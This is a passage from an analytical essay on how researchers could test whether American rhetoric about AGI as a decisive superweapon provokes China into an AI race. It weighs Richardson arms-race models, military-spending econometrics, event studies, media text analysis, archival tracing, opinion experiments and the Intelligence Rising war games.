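Suppose an American declaration raises only China's k, from 0.3 to 0.4. China's level rises from 5 to about 6.9, and America's rises in response from 5 to about 6.2. Both levels would be the same if China did not react to America at all but had a g of about 3.5, so the levels alone can't show whether China was provoked or ambitious. The difference would appear if America halved its level and kept it there, because a provoked China would fall to about 4.5 and an ambitious one would stay at about 6.9.

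AI brings in revenue and missiles don't, so the burden, a, is probably smaller for AI. If a were 0.35 instead of 0.5, countries with a k of 0.3 would settle at 20 instead of 5, and a small increase in k would remove the steady level altogether.

### What military budgets have shown

Richardson fitted his model to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry seeking orders, or because both countries are responding to a third.

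Economists have since worked with much longer records. Most surveys of their results, including *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007), found only limited evidence that rivals react to each other's military spending in a stable way. *Arms Race Modeling* reports tests on twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racers, and in most pairs the two countries' spending was independent. The best exception was India and Pakistan, whose military spending showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction between 1962 and 1997. That pattern seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both became nuclear powers.

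These results don't prove that rivals ignore each other. Last year's budget predicts this year's so well that it leaves little for the rival's budget to explain, and the estimates change with the choice of exchange rate or equation. Smith warns that researchers have enough freedom in these choices to keep searching until they get results that fit what they already believed.

Data on AI would be worse. China published its national AI plan in 2017, so annual figures since then give fewer than ten observations for each country. Companies do most of the spending, and there is no agreed way to choose between counting money, chips or model quality. The usual estimates also assume that k is constant, but the critics claim that a declaration changes it.

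### Event studies

An event study compares what happened just after a dated event with what would probably have happened without it. For AGI, the events would be declarations such as the call for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, and the outcomes might be Chinese government tenders, new state funds, or the share prices of Chinese chip makers. Share prices move within minutes, but they show what investors expect Beijing to do, and investors can be wrong.

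The main difficulty is separating the effect of words from the effect of other events that happen at the same time. DeepSeek's R1, Trump's return to office and the announcement of Stargate all came within two days in January 2025. So did a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer reports. The Bank of China's promise to the AI industry followed within days, and nobody could tell from the dates which of these, if any, prompted it.

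The Manhattan Project proposal has the same problem. Thirteen days after the commission published it, the Commerce Department added about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist and restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban was so quick and specific that it is easy to attribute to the controls. A decision to speed up AI research would take much longer, and by then there would be many more possible causes.

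Richardson's equations show how slow the response could be. Suppose a pair of declarations raised k from 0.3 to 0.4 in both countries, with time in years. Each country's effort would eventually double from 5 to 10, but it would reach only about 5.5 after one year and 6.3 after three. A study of only the first few months would find almost none of this increase.

Governments also anticipate each other, which is why *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) treats expectations as one of the main issues in estimating arms race models. In January 2025 Trump gave officials 180 days to write the AI Action Plan, so Beijing had half a year's notice. If Chinese planners had guessed its contents and moved early, the study would find no change when the plan came out, and might even suggest that China had provoked the Americans.

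The best event to study would be an unexpected change in wording with no policy attached. Trump's order to adopt the term "super intelligence" comes closest, but he signed it four days after Xi left Washington, where the two governments had been discussing the term, so it was hardly a surprise to Beijing.

### Counting words

Text analysis can measure how common the race story is and when it spread. For CSET's 2020 study *Mainframes*, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used the idea to explain events, though a growing share criticised it or used it to call for change. In the United States, those calls came most often from people in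 technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

A larger follow-up was less reassuring. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) found 125,567 articles about AI in American news sources from 2012 to 2020. Competition appeared in 1,702 of them, far more often than killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush, the other three ideas they looked for. They suggested that foreign policy writers took up the competition story first and outlets for general readers then converged on it.

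Neither study measured an effect on policy. Their category is much broader than the superweapon framing, since the follow-up counted any mention of AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race". A story about Google competing with Amazon could qualify. Only 2.6% of the articles used any of the four ideas, so most of what Americans read about AI in those years didn't describe a race. The period studied ends before any of the declarations about AGI.

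Researchers could apply the method to Chinese policy documents, checking whether the claim that AGI will be decisive appears there after Americans make it. They would have to read the documents as well as search for keywords, because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. The study would also have to start years before the American declarations, so that phrases Xi was already using aren't mistaken for responses to them.

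Even a perfect count of Chinese public statements about American rhetoric would measure only what Beijing wants people to read. Chinese officials may condemn American talk of an arms race to foreign audiences while using it at home to win budgets. They may also say nothing about an American idea because they take it seriously.

### Internal records

Process tracing follows a decision step by step through the records of the people who made it. Researchers hope to find documents like Beria's covering letter on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In it he gave the American programme as his reason, not a theory that the weapon would be decisive, so the evidence has to be precise enough to tell these two reasons apart.

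Finding a memo that cites American speeches would change a historian's estimate much more than failing to find one. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the superweapon framing changed Chinese policy. If it did, she expects a 30% chance of finding such a memo, and if it didn't, a 2% chance. Finding one would raise her estimate to about 87%, while finding nothing would lower it only to about 23%.

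The memo would still need careful reading, because officials write strategically to each other too. A Chinese ministry could quote Trump to get money for something it already wanted, much as Soviet industry used Star Wars. A historian would have to check whether deadlines and plans changed after the memo, and how far fear, rather than a desire for prestige, explained any changes. Hatz cites a study of the American and Soviet space race that emphasises prestige, and a government that wants to look like a great power may hurry even if it feels safe.

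Beijing's records on AI are closed and may stay closed. Historians got access to the Soviet files only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Until Beijing's records open, researchers have to rely on leaked minutes, interviews with advisers and government tenders, which over-represent companies and scholars and under-represent the people who make the decisions.

American records will open sooner. The public can request a president's papers five years after he leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030, although secret material may take decades longer. Researchers could use those papers to check whether American officials took Chinese actions as proof of a race, and what evidence they had. That would test the fourth link in the critics' chain without Chinese records, though it would not show what Chinese leaders thought.

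### Experiments on public opinion

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to different messages, so a difference between the groups' answers is very probably due to the message. The clearest example on this subject is an American experiment described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Some participants read a short article in which a White House official called for heavy spending to stay ahead of China. Others read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people. Only Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%.

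The call to beat China, the closest of the three to the superweapon framing, had little effect. But everyone in the survey, including those who saw no article, had first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment could therefore measure the added effect of a call to win, but not the effect of that statement itself. The respondents were also the speaker's own voters, so their answers are evidence of whether race talk wins support in America, but hardly any evidence of whether it alarms anyone in China.

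A rival's acts seem to move Americans more. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39% supported developing AI weapons, rising to 53% if another country was building them. In Richardson's terms, these respondents have a k above zero. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose founder, Eric Schmidt, has warned for years about Chinese AI. Answers to a hypothetical question are also poor predictors of how people would react to real news.

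*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This is consistent with the worry that warnings about AGI make it seem more worth having. But people who think AI is powerful could also expect both more risk and more military value from it. The survey didn't vary what respondents heard about AI, so it doesn't show whether warnings caused their support.

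Researchers can also run experiments on the Chinese public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China, that varied the features of proposed AI rules. A similar experiment could vary what people read about America. It should vary statements and actions separately, because statements may matter mostly by changing how people interpret actions. Suppose 40% of Chinese respondents support a national AGI project after reading about neither, 42% after reading a speech about American dominance, 50% after reading about a chip ban, and 65% after reading both. Researchers who tested only the speech would conclude that it hardly mattered, although it added 15 points among people who also read about the ban.

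The public does not set China's AI policy, so such results would be suggestive at best. For instance, students in China ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction in a survey reported by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, while Chinese regulators were already writing rules about loss of control over AI. Officials would make better subjects, but those still serving have good reason to decline or give the approved answer. Retired officials and policy scholars are easier to reach, though they might worry more or less about America than serving officials do.

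### War games

War games put people under something like the pressure leaders would face. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game they helped design. Four teams play as two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, openly or in secret, without knowing what the others have chosen. The teams move towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Dice help decide whether the finished AI is safe.

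In quite a few games, the side behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and players often broke the agreements they made. The facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one said no. Almost every team about to deploy its AI had the option to wait because of safety concerns, and none took it. The three people who ran the games came away more worried about a war over AI, and thinking that the side behind needs a guarantee, agreed beforehand, that it will keep its independence.

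That matches the logic of preventive attack, but it is weak evidence about the superweapon framing. The rules reward teams for reaching certain goals first, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum. Players learn from the rules that advanced AI brings power, so the game shows how people behave once they believe something like the superweapon claim. The study had no comparison group that believed otherwise.

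The players were also unusual in that many worked in AI or were training to. Most of the face-to-face games took place in Britain, and only one was in Asia, in Singapore. Players tended to play China as steady and careful about safety, which may reflect their own politics more than how Beijing would act. The three facilitators judged the results of open-ended moves themselves, and their later reflections are the main data. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

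A better design would keep the rules the same and vary only the briefing. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would hear that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, and the other half would hear that AGI will be a powerful general technology. If the first briefing raised the share of games that end in an attack from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 games with each briefing to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 186 is more than four times as many as Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran in almost four years. Shorter games, or games that record each decision separately, would make the experiment more practical, and recruiting Chinese players would make it more relevant.

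### Rival predictions

If Chinese spending rose some months after an American speech and a chip ban, nearly every explanation would fit. The explanations lead to different predictions when only one thing changes, for example if an American president made an alarming claim about AGI and no new controls followed, or if American companies slowed down while the speeches continued. The table assumes that researchers could see China's budgets and files.

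| Hypothesis | Timing | Budgets | Secrecy | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American words provoke China by themselves (they raise its g) | New programmes follow prominent declarations, even when no controls or models come with them | New money goes to AGI in particular, beyond earlier plans | Restrictions tighten after declarations | Officials give the claim that AGI is decisive as a reason to hurry |
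| American acts provoke China, whatever anyone says (its k is high and speeches don't change it) | New programmes follow chip controls and strong American models | Money goes where the act hurt, such as chip-making or network defence, and falls if America slows down | Restrictions tighten when foreigners attack or steal | Officials discuss controls and capabilities and seldom mention speeches |
| American words change how China interprets American acts (they raise its k) | New programmes follow acts, and are larger when hostile words come with them | The same act leads to more spending if officials have called it part of a race | Restrictions tighten most after acts that Americans have described as attempts to win | Officials quote speeches to explain what an act was for |
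| China would build AGI anyway (its g is high and its k is close to zero) | New programmes follow Chinese plans, profits and technical progress | Spending stays on its earlier path even if America slows down | Companies restrict access for commercial reasons | Officials discuss growth and prestige, and treat America as a benchmark |
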